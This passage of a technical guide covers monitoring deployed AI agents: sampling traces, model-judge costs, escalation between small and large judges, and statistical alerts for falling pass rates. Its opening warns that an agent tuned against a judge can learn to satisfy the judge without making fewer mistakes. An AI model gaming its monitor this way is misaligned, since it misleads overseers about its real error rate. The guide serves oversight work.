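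Tuning an agent against the judge also invalidates the correction of flag rates. Tuning removes the faults that the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses, so the judge's recall falls while the correction still uses the old value. Sauron's 97% has the same limitation, because Sanayei and colleagues measured it on fixed faults and left training against the judge for future work.

Developers can still use a judge to tune an agent if they measure the result another way. Human labels and rules on tool calls both work, provided that nobody uses them to select or train the agent. If the judge's flag rate falls from 4% to 1% but people still find faults in 5% of random traces, the agent has learned to satisfy the judge without making fewer mistakes.

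## Checking every trace or only a sample

An operator checks live traces either to learn how often the agent fails or to find the runs in which it failed. A modest random sample is enough to estimate the failure rate at almost any volume of traffic, but it is a poor way to find individual failures because it misses those in the unsampled traces.

### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose a reviewer reads n randomly chosen traces and finds that a share p of them are faulty. The 95% interval around that share has this margin on either side:

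margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 5% of a sample of 1,000 traces are faulty, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The total number of traces matters only slightly, and only when the sample is a large part of the traffic. The margin is 1.3 points if the 1,000 traces come from 20,000, and 1.4 if they come from two million. An agent whose traffic grows a hundredfold therefore doesn't need a larger sample to get about the same margin.

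Narrowing the interval requires reading many more traces. Reading 100 traces gives a margin of 4.3 points and reading 10,000 gives 0.4, so a hundred times as many traces makes the estimate ten times as precise. If a model judge reads the traces, its errors widen the interval further.

The formula also assumes traces are independent, but traces from one session often share a fault. If the 1,000 traces come from 200 sessions with five traces each, and the correlation between faults within a session is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large and the margin grows to 2.0 points. Spreading the sample over more sessions reduces this effect.

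A sample large enough for the whole agent can be too small for one group of users. If 5% of sessions resume after an idle hour, as those affected by the Claude Code bug did, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. At a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error for that group would be about 6 percentage points.

### Finding individual failures

Now suppose that an agent produces 100,000 traces a day and that ten of them contain a rare, serious fault, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of the ten is:

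chance = 1 − (1 − sampling rate)^10

| Sampling rate | Chance of including at least one | Average number included |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 65% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

A 1% sample will probably contain none of the ten faulty traces, but the operator can't conclude from this that the fault doesn't exist. If 1,000 sampled traces are all sound, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or almost 400 traces a day.

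If the fault keeps occurring, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one case within 30 days. That may be soon enough for a bug in the wording of replies, but it is much too late for wrong refunds, because about 300 customers would be affected by then and the sample would include only about three of them.

A judge that checks every trace with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with at most ten real faults. If each false alarm takes five minutes to review, that adds up to 83 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten full-time reviewers.

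### Judge tokens and human review

The daily cost of checking has two parts:

judge cost per trace = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

total cost = traces × sampling rate × (judge cost per trace + flag rate × review cost)

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists Claude Sonnet 5 at a promotional launch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the judge reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, a judgement costs 2.5 cents. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assumes $5 per human judgement, which matches five minutes of work at $60 an hour. The next table applies these figures to the 100,000 traces with ten serious faults, and assumes the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

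| | All traces | 10% at random | 1% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge cost per day | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| Flagged traces | 1,009 | 101 | 10 |
| Review cost per day | $5,045 | $504 | $50 |
| Total | $7,545 | $754 | $75 |
| Serious faults found | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cost per fault found | $838 | $838 | $838 |

Human review costs twice as much as the judge, so halving the false-alarm rate would save about as much as getting the judge for free.

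The last row is the same in all three columns because a random sample reduces the cost and the number of faults found by the same factor. If finding one of these faults is worth more than $838, the operator should judge every trace. If it is worth less, random judging is worthwhile only for estimating how often the agent fails, whatever the sampling rate. This assumes that every fault found is equally valuable. Often the first case is worth far more than later ones because it lets a developer fix the cause, and then a small sample can make sense for finding faults too.

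The operator can lower the cost per fault by judging traces that are more likely to be faulty. If a cheap filter picked out 10,000 traces containing eight of the ten faults, the same judge would find about seven of those faults for $786, or $109 each.

### Choosing which traces to judge

Rules on tool calls are the cheapest filter and can run on every trace. Teams can then use the model judge mainly for what the rules can't test.

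The operator can also set the sampling rate by what a mistake would cost. Suppose one refund in 1,000 has an error of a kind the judge catches 90% of the time. By the same calculation, finding each wrong refund costs about $88. Judging every refund is then worth the money if a mistake typically loses more than that and the judge runs early enough to prevent or recover the loss. The operator can sample traces at a much lower rate when the agent only looked up an order.

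Other filters select traces that show signs of trouble, such as errors, unusual length or complaints. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) compares this approach with random selection. Without calling a model, its program detects when users rephrase or correct themselves, ask for a human or express thanks, and when agents repeat themselves, make failed tool calls or run in loops. It includes thanks because good runs can also be instructive.

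Each of three methods selected 100 traces from existing runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Without knowing which method had selected a trace, three annotators decided whether it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one idea to improve the agent.

| Selection | Informative traces | Failed runs in the sample | Informative among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 37% | 41% |
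| At least ten user messages | 74% | 70% | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 52% | 67% |

Both filters clearly beat random selection. The difference between 82% and 74% could be due to chance, but the two filters chose different traces. Length mostly selected failed runs, while the signals also found silent faults, such as policy violations in successful runs.

The benchmark differs from live traffic in ways that could change these results. More than a third of the randomly selected runs had failed, so random selection already found many failures. At a failure rate of 5%, a random batch of 100 would contain only about five, and a good filter could help much more. However, a language model simulated the users, and real users may complain less clearly or not at all. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their signals miss runs that look fluent and normal but are factually wrong.

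Every filter misses some faults. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) point out that extreme latency may be unrelated to quality, that a classifier favours known problems, and that user feedback misses whatever users don't report. They recommend including some random traces in every batch, which is the only way to find faults that no filter describes.

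### Weighting a selected sample

A sample chosen for signs of trouble gives a misleading failure rate. In Chen and colleagues' test, 70% of the long conversations had failed, almost twice the share in the random sample. A dashboard has the same bias if it shows the average score from a judge that scores only traces with errors or complaints.

The operator can correct this by recording each trace's probability of selection and weighting the trace by one divided by that probability. A trace from a group sampled at 1% then counts as 100 traces. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The made-up example below applies it to a stratified sample, in which the operator divides the traces into groups and sets a sampling rate for each.

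| Group | Traces | Sampling rate | Traces read | Faulty | Weight | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refund | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Error or complaint | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| All others | 95,000 | 1% | 950 | 19 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,950 | 339 | | 3,120 |

Without weights, the failure rate would appear to be 339 ÷ 2,950, or 11.5%. With weights it is 3.1%.

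This sample finds 339 faulty traces, while a random sample of the same size would find only about 92. But its estimate of the overall rate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points compared with 0.6 for the random sample. This is because more than half of the estimated faults come from the 19 found in the last group, each of which counts as 100. An operator who mainly wants the overall rate can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the ordinary traces.

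The weights are correct only if the recorded probabilities are. If a trace could enter the sample in two independent ways, with probabilities of 25% and 1%, its overall probability of selection is 1 − 0.75 × 0.99 = 25.75%. Assigning each trace to exactly one group, as in the table, avoids this calculation. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that surrounds a model in an agent, records the group and probability of selection for every run in its general sample. That sample contains 20 runs with full marks and 60 without for each combination of model and software.

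Weighting can't correct a sample if some traces had no chance of being selected. An operator who reads only conversations with at least ten user messages can't estimate from them how often shorter ones fail. Giving the shorter conversations even a 1% chance of being selected solves this problem.

### From a small judge to a large one

Escalation is another way to avoid paying for an expensive judge on every trace. A small, cheap judge scores everything and passes only some cases to a larger one. CARGO's abstention works similarly but passes cases to people.

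Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested escalation with JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe. JEV writes no text. It receives a question with a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. JEV judges the case, and its highest probability serves as its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, JEV's answer stands.
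3. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the case without seeing JEV's answer, and its verdict is final.

In the timing test, 1,000 judgements cost $0.044 with JEV and $12.18 with GPT-6. In the main test, the judge had to choose the better reply in each of 1,610 pairs.

| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Escalation | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
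| Hard questions of correctness (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31% | 41% |

Overall, escalation was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone at less than half the cost. The saving was smaller on hard questions because JEV's confidence was low more often. In a separate analysis of 4,850 judgements, Li and colleagues found that escalating by confidence gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost, so the confidence score helps somewhat in choosing which judgements to escalate.

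The right threshold depends on the task. Li and colleagues recommend running both judges on about 100 labelled cases and choosing the lowest threshold at which the accuracy loss stays within two percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. This rule carries about a 5% risk of losing more than two points, compared with about 45% if the operator relies on the measured loss alone. In a live test on two new, harder sets, the rule escalated 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and cut the cost by a quarter.

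Escalation can't correct mistakes that the small judge makes with confidence. JEV's error rate on its confident verdicts was 7.9% when the worse reply was the more elaborate one, and 1.5% when the better reply was. A very weak first judge can cause too much escalation instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast judges, describes a case where the first judge was close to guessing and the system had to escalate 92 to 100% of items.

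The larger judge may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-scored texts. On 84 of JEV's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. In these tests, escalating from JEV to the language models mainly saved money. It cost less than half as much as the best language-model judge on seven of the nine sets, but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

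### Escalation on agent traces

Those tests used short texts. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, ran JEV on 5,219 agent traces from four benchmarks to decide whether the agent had done something unsafe or unauthorised. They compared it with four language models that give a verdict and explain it. GLM-5.2 had the highest average F1 of the four. JEV cost $0.000195 per trace and typically took one second, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.0149 and took 33 seconds.

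Wang and Gao suggest using JEV to screen traces and a language model to review the flagged ones, but didn't test the combination. Across the four benchmarks, their counts give JEV a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and GLM-5.2 a recall of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The rough estimates in the table apply these rates to 100,000 traces, assuming that 1% are unsafe and each human review costs $5.

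| | Judge cost | Unsafe traces flagged, of 1,000 | False alarms | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV on all traces | $20 | 758 | 16,031 | $83,900 |
| GLM-5.2 on all traces | $1,489 | 532 | 2,111 | $13,200 |
| JEV, then GLM-5.2 on flagged traces | $269 | 404 | 342 | $3,700 |

JEV is by far the cheapest judge to run, but using it alone is by far the most expensive design because people have to read its false alarms. Combining the two judges is cheap but misses 60% of the unsafe traces, because a person reads a trace only if both judges flag it.

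The last row assumes that the two judges err independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found on other material, the combination would catch more unsafe traces but also raise more false alarms. The rates come from benchmarks with many unsafe runs and could differ in live traffic. JEV also returned no valid verdict for 237 of the 5,219 traces, so almost 5% would need another check.

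Sending only flagged traces to the larger judge reduces false alarms but doesn't catch faults that the small judge missed. The operator can catch some of these by also sending the larger judge any traces that the small judge passed with low confidence. A small random sample of the confident passes should also go to the larger judge or a person, because otherwise nobody would notice if the small judge began to miss a whole type of fault.

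### Repeated calls on the same case

A judge may give the same text different scores on repeated readings. Averaging the scores reduces this random variation. If a judge's scores for a case have variance σ² and the operator averages n of them, the standard error of the average is √(σ² ÷ n). Saha and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many cases. Their method, ROBIN, always gives the next call to the case with the highest σ² ÷ n, so each case ends up with calls in proportion to its variance.

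Suppose three cases have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, and there are 20 calls to divide among them. ROBIN gives them 1, 4 and 15 calls, so all three have a standard error of 0.32. With an equal split of about seven calls each, the worst standard error would be 0.47, and reducing it to 0.32 would take 45 calls in total.

In practice, nobody knows the variances in advance. A second version, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates them by giving every case the same number of calls. It then uses deliberately high estimates so that it doesn't cut a case's calls too early. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 chatbot replies, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge of helpfulness. After 50,000 calls, the largest error in any reply's average score was 0.27. Dividing the calls equally gave an error of 0.41 after 50,000 calls and 0.29 after 100,000, so the adaptive method needed about half as many calls for a similar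 result.

However, the initial phase alone took about 20 calls per reply. When Saha and colleagues cut this to about 11 calls, the error stopped improving and the advantage over equal shares disappeared. The method is therefore unsuitable for live traffic, where most traces get one call or none. It could suit a small set of traces for which the operator needs accurate individual scores.

For an overall failure rate, it is better to judge more traces once than fewer traces repeatedly. With B calls in total and k calls per trace, the variance of the average score is:

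variance = (k × variation between traces + variation between calls) ÷ B

This is smallest when k is 1. Repeated calls also can't correct an error the judge makes every time, which is why three votes barely helped Mohammadi's step judge.

### Sampling settings in AgentCore, Foundry and Langfuse

In AgentCore, the operator chooses what percentage of sessions to judge. AWS's *Create online evaluation* gives a range from 0.01% to 100% and a default of 10%, with up to five filters and ten evaluators per configuration. In AWS's Python toolkit, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1%, so a developer who is used to 1.0 meaning 100% could judge far fewer sessions than intended.

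Limits on volume can also prevent full coverage. AgentCore evaluations can process up to one million tokens per minute per account in large regions, according to AWS. At 10,500 tokens per judgement, that is 95 judgements a minute. An agent with 100,000 traces a day averages 69 a minute, so one evaluator could check every trace at the average rate, but perhaps not at busy times. Two evaluators would need an average of 138 judgements a minute, which is over the limit.

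In Langfuse, a platform for recording and evaluating traces, a rule combines filters, a sampling rate and one or more evaluators. Before switching on a judge, the operator can see how much traffic matched the filters in the past seven days and what the judge would cost. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* also describes code evaluators, which suit cheap checks on every trace, and batch evaluation of past traces. If a complaint reveals a new kind of fault, the operator can use batch evaluation to search old traces for it, provided the system kept them.

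Microsoft's *Continuously evaluate your AI agents (preview)*, which covers an older version of Foundry, combines a sampling percentage with an hourly cap of at most 1,000 requests. Its example uses 15% and 250 requests. With these settings, Foundry would evaluate 60 requests in an hour with 400. In an hour with 5,000, the cap would reduce the sampling rate to 5%. A simple average of the sampled results would then give quiet hours too much weight. If the agent fails more often under heavy load, this would make it look better than it is. Weighting each result by the inverse of the actual sampling rate for its hour corrects this.

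Microsoft has since announced a preview of "intelligent trace sampling", which filters live traces for the most informative ones (Kohlmeier, 2026, *Build 2026*). The average score of the selected traces is useful as a failure rate only if the operator also knows how likely each trace was to be selected.

### The case for checking everything

A check that is supposed to prevent harm has to cover every case. A check that runs before 10% of payments can stop at most 10% of the wrong ones. Payments, deletions and messages to customers are difficult or impossible to reverse, and sampling them leaves most mistakes to be found by the people they affect.

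The usual objection to checking every trace is the price of the judge. Chen and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that doing this with a language model was too expensive at scale. At the price Wang and Gao report for JEV, 100,000 traces cost about $20, less than four human reviews at $5 each. But their traces were short, averaging about 4,600 input tokens. Reading the 119,000 tokens of context in a typical TraceLab step would cost about half a cent at JEV's price and 24 cents with Claude Sonnet 5. The average TraceLab request cost $1.01, so judging every request with Sonnet 5 could raise the bill by about a quarter.

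When judging is this cheap, the main obstacle to full coverage is the time people spend on false alarms. The operator can limit that time by having people read all flags on large refunds and other actions that are hard to undo, but only a random sample of the rest. The unread flags stay attached to their traces, so a developer can search them when a new fault is found.

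## Alerts on errors and falling scores

People can't read every flag, so an operator needs alerts for the problems that matter most. The simplest alerts use errors that the software has already recorded.

### Errors in the trace

| Error | What the trace contains | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | A tool span with an error type | A bug in the tool, or a service that is down |
| Timeout | A span that stops at the time limit | A slow or overloaded tool |
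| Refused call | A permission or policy error | A forbidden action, or a change in permissions |
| Malformed call | A validation error | Wrong arguments from the model, or a change in the tool's schema |
| Call that never returns | A tool call without a result | A crashed process |
| Step limit | The maximum number of steps and no final reply | A loop, or a task that is too long |

A tool call that times out may still have gone through. If a refund call times out and the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice. Calls that never return are easy to miss, since recording software usually exports a span only when the span ends. A check has to look for tool calls that still have no result after, say, ten minutes.

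A task can still succeed after a tool error. Suppose 4% of order lookups time out at random and the agent makes up to three attempts. In 100,000 tasks, the traces will contain about 4,170 timeouts, but only about six tasks will fail all three attempts. If an outage instead blocks every lookup in 4% of tasks, the retries fail too, and 4,000 tasks fail. The operator should therefore count tool errors and failed tasks separately, using the first to find which service needs repair and the second to judge how urgent the repair is.

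A run can also fail without any error. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found seven runs that had stopped. Statistical monitors missed them, but a five-line check for an empty final step or a bare tool call caught all seven. Another check compared each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It caught 46% of the corrupted results Dubey inserted and raised no false alarms on 1,825 sound runs.

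Failures are harder to detect when the agent gives a complete and confident answer. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of 112 wrong answers for which the agent had used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model, so an alert on exceptions would have missed them. When the agent checked its work, it only confirmed that the calculation was consistent with that model.

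### Severe events and fixed thresholds

Some events, such as a refund to the wrong customer, are so serious that a single one justifies an alert. The check for such an event must raise very few false alarms, so it is usually a rule. Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* describes several patterns for detecting leaked secrets. One matches the fixed text that surrounds a private key, so it rarely raises a false alarm. Another matches any value assigned to a field with a name like "password", and Grafana recommends using it for review at first.

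Most faults matter only when they become common. The usual alert for these is a fixed threshold, such as Grafana's example of a pass rate below 90%. Its reliability depends on the number of traces. Suppose an agent has a steady pass rate of 92% and a judge scores 50 traces an hour. The hourly pass rate will fall below 90% by chance in 21% of hours, causing about five false alarms a day. If the rule instead uses the last 24 hours, with 1,200 traces, the pass rate will be below 90% on about one day in 200.

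With the longer window, a complete failure would still set off the alert within about half an hour, but the alert would stay on for almost a day after an hour-long failure.

Some monitoring systems can instead delay an alert until a value has been bad for a set time. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* advises against this because every brief recovery resets the timer. If a service failed completely for five minutes out of every ten, a rule that requires ten bad minutes in a row would never trigger an alert.

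### Error budgets with fast and slow windows

An error budget is the number of failures that a target allows. If the target is 99.9% success over 30 days, one request in 1,000 may fail. The burn rate measures how fast the service uses up this budget:

burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ allowed failure rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three. Google recommends notifying someone immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. Slower alerts cover smaller problems that last longer.

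Each alert also has a shorter window, and fires only if the burn rate is too high in both. The long window prevents alerts about brief disturbances, and the short one ends the alert soon after the problem stops. The last two columns of the table show the failure rate that sets off each alert for two targets.

| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Target 99.9% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
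| Immediate | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 144% |
| Immediate | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 60% |
| Next working day | 1 day | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 30% |
| Next working day | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

With a target of 90%, the fastest alert can never fire, because it would require more than 100% of requests to fail. This matters for agents because their targets are often much lower than those of ordinary web services. An operator could lower the burn-rate threshold for the one-hour window to 5, so that the alert fires when half of all runs fail.

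The short windows also need enough traces. If a judge scores 400 traces a day, a five-minute window contains only one or two of them. Short windows work for tool errors, which the software records on every trace, but judge scores need windows of several hours or days. For services with little traffic, Google suggests combining related services, sending artificial requests, or choosing a lower target or a longer window.

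Grafana can create a target and a burn-rate alert from a judge's pass rate. It recommends a target once it has 50 scores from the last 28 days, but 50 scores are a weak basis for one. If 45 of 50 traces pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A pass rate that falls from 90% to 88.5% and stays there may never cross a threshold on any single day. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations over time. To detect a fall, the operator calculates this sum after each new score:

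new sum = max(0, old sum + (baseline − score) ÷ σ − k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score when nothing is wrong. The allowance k makes the sum shrink on normal days, and the sum never goes below zero, so a run of good days can't offset a later decline. The alert fires when the sum exceeds a limit h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the change the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. With k = 0.5, a limit of 3.5 gives one false alarm per 200 scores on average, and a limit of 5.07 gives one per 1,000.

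In the made-up example below, a judge scores 400 traces a day and the baseline pass rate is 90%. Chance alone gives the daily pass rate a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| Day | Pass rate | (90 − pass rate) ÷ 1.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.0% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 90.5% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 88.5% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
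| 7 | 89.5% | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 9 | 88.0% | 1.33 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 1.67 | 4.33 |

The alert fires on day 10, although no single day is as much as two standard deviations below the baseline. A likely date for the change is the day after the sum was last zero, here day 5, so the operator would first look at what changed around then. The average pass rate since that day is 88.2%.

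*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a chart that detects changes in both directions (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a rule that fires when one value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The table shows the average number of values before an alert.

| Lasting change | Simple rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
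| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one score a day, the cumulative sum finds a change of one standard deviation in 10 days, while the simple rule takes 44. The simple rule is slightly faster for large changes, so it makes sense to use both.

An operator can also update the sum after every trace instead of once a day, using the version Bourazas gives for yes-or-no results. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13%, each failed trace adds 0.886 to the sum and each passed trace subtracts 0.114. The operator has to calculate or simulate a separate limit for this version.

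### How much data a small decline needs

A common way to confirm a decline is to compare two periods. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real, the approximate number of traces in each period is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. For a fall from 90% to 87%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 traces.

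| Fall from 90% to | Traces in each period | Days at 400 traces a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | Half a day |
| 85% | 680 | 2 |
| 87% | 1,770 | 4 to 5 |
| 89% | 14,700 | 37 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many traces. With a long, stable history, the earlier pass rate is known almost exactly, and detecting the fall to 87% takes only about 840 traces from the new period. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes this kind of calculation.

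Judge errors increase the number of traces needed. If a judge has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a rise in the true failure rate from 10% to 13% increases the share of traces it flags only from 12.5% to 14.75%. Detecting that difference takes about 3,650 traces in each period, twice as many as with an error-free judge.

### Repeated looks and many measures

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it runs once. If it runs on new data every day for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Repeatedly testing the same growing set of traces raises the chance less because the tests share data, but ten evenly spaced tests still bring it to about 19%.

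Testing many measures also raises the risk of false alarms. An operator who tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alerts. It suits a list of possible problems for someone to review, where a few false alarms do little harm. *evalci* offers the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might otherwise leave out of the results.

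In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five common methods on 30 simulated days of census data in which nothing changed. The worst was the population stability index, which divides each measure into ranges and compares the share of records in each range with the baseline. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on none with 300 or more. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2 regardless of the number of records, but with ten ranges and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for 50 records and 0.03 for 300. Any fixed limit on the difference between two distributions has this weakness, including limits on changes in how often the agent calls each tool.

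Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results don't support this. Each of the three methods that had a corrected version raised the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

Sequential tests address the problem of repeated looks. One approach fixes the number and timing of looks in advance and uses a stricter limit at each. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, develops a more flexible approach, with p-values that remain valid whenever the user looks. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) uses the corresponding intervals, called confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore look every hour and stop at any time, but each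 interval is wider than an ordinary one based on the same data.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to alerts. They estimate the failure rate from many automatic verdicts and a few human labels, as PPI++ does. Their alert fires when the lower limit for the average failure rate since launch exceeds the upper limit for the baseline rate plus a tolerance. The operator can set the chance of any false alarm to, for example, 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

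Because this method uses the average since launch, it can be slow to detect a late decline. If an agent fails 10% of the time for 100 days and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 25 days to reach 12%. A cumulative-sum chart would react much sooner, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An operator could use the chart to decide when to investigate and the stricter test for major decisions, such as withdrawing an agent.

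### Traces that depend on one another

Like the sampling formula, these calculations assume independent traces. But an early misunderstanding can spoil several requests in a session, each user tends to make similar requests, and one large customer with an unusual request can lower the pass rate for a whole day.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on tests that ask several questions about the same text. On one test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, so an operator would need about nine times as many such questions for the same precision. The correlation was milder in the earlier sampling example, where five traces per session increased the variance 2.2 times. At that level, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 3,900 traces in each period instead of 1,770. Calculating the standard error from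 whole sessions or users, instead of single traces, avoids false precision.

A day's scores can also depend on the previous day's, for example when a difficult project lasts all week. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values reduces a cumulative-sum chart's average time between false alarms from 200 values to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors.

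### A worse agent or a different measurement

A real fall in the score can have causes other than the agent. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the users, the documents an agent searches, its tools and its refusal policy can all change after launch. The judge and the logging can change too.

| Cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Different task mix | Compare pass rates within each type of task |
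| Different judge | Score a fixed set of old traces again |
| Broken logging | Count missing fields, missing traces and failed judgements |
| Worse agent or tools | Run the old and new versions on the same tasks |

As with reads per edit, a change in the task mix alone can cause the decline. If the agent passes 92% of refund requests and 82% of other requests, its overall pass rate falls from 90% to 87% when refunds drop from 80% to 50% of requests.

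To test the judge, the operator needs old traces with their original scores and the exact text that the judge read. Suppose the judge once passed 450 of 500 such traces and now passes 435, with 20 verdicts changed from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. Miller recommends analysing the differences on each item when two sets of scores cover the same items. Here, this method shows that the pass rate fell by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.9, so the judge has almost certainly become stricter. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples would give an interval from a 7-point fall to a 1-point rise, and the operator could miss the change.

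If the old traces get the same scores as before, the judge is probably not the cause, but the logging still could be. For example, an update might stop recording tool results, and the judge would then fail well-supported replies because the evidence is missing from the trace. Scoring the old traces again wouldn't reveal this, because they still contain their tool results.

A score can also fall because the monitoring changed. Grafana keeps a history of edits to each evaluation rule, so users can check whether someone changed the filter or the sampling rate just before the drop. It also labels the judge's model separately from the agent's, and its automatic analysis reports a failed query as "no data" instead of zero.

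If none of these explains the decline, the agent or its tools have probably changed. Running the old and new versions of the agent on the same stored requests, with simulated tools so that no refund is issued twice, can show which change is responsible. If the old version now does just as badly with the current tools, the new version isn't the cause.

A planned model change may also require new baselines. Dubey's statistical monitor predicts each step's measurements from the earlier steps and keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors. After training on sound runs from a Qwen model, it raised alarms on 75% of sound runs from a Llama model and couldn't tell sound runs from bad ones. Retraining it on sound Llama runs raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89.

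### Finding what the failed traces share

Once an alert seems real, the operator can group the affected traces by agent version, type of task, tool, error type and failed rubric question. If most of the failures have one of these in common, that is a good place to start. Grafana can automatically add failed conversations to a collection for review. In its example, this happens only if every check in the evaluation fails, so an operator who wants to collect all policy violations should put the policy check in its own evaluation.

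Insights Generator, which Manglik and colleagues developed at Scale AI, looks for patterns that such labels don't capture. It receives a set of traces and a question, such as why some runs fail:

1. A coordinating model sends out several "scouts", which are models that read a small sample of traces and suggest hypotheses.
2. The coordinator chooses the most promising hypotheses and gives each to an "investigator".
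3. The investigator tests its hypothesis on all the traces. A model extracts the relevant feature from each trace, and Python code compares how common it is in different groups, such as failed and successful runs.
4. The investigator marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
5. The coordinator either asks for more work or writes a report on the confirmed findings, with their frequency and example traces.

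The models receive only summaries and totals from the Python environment, so the full set of traces doesn't have to fit into any model's context. At the refund desk, a scout might notice a failed run on an order with two items. An investigator could then check whether runs with such orders fail more often across all traces.

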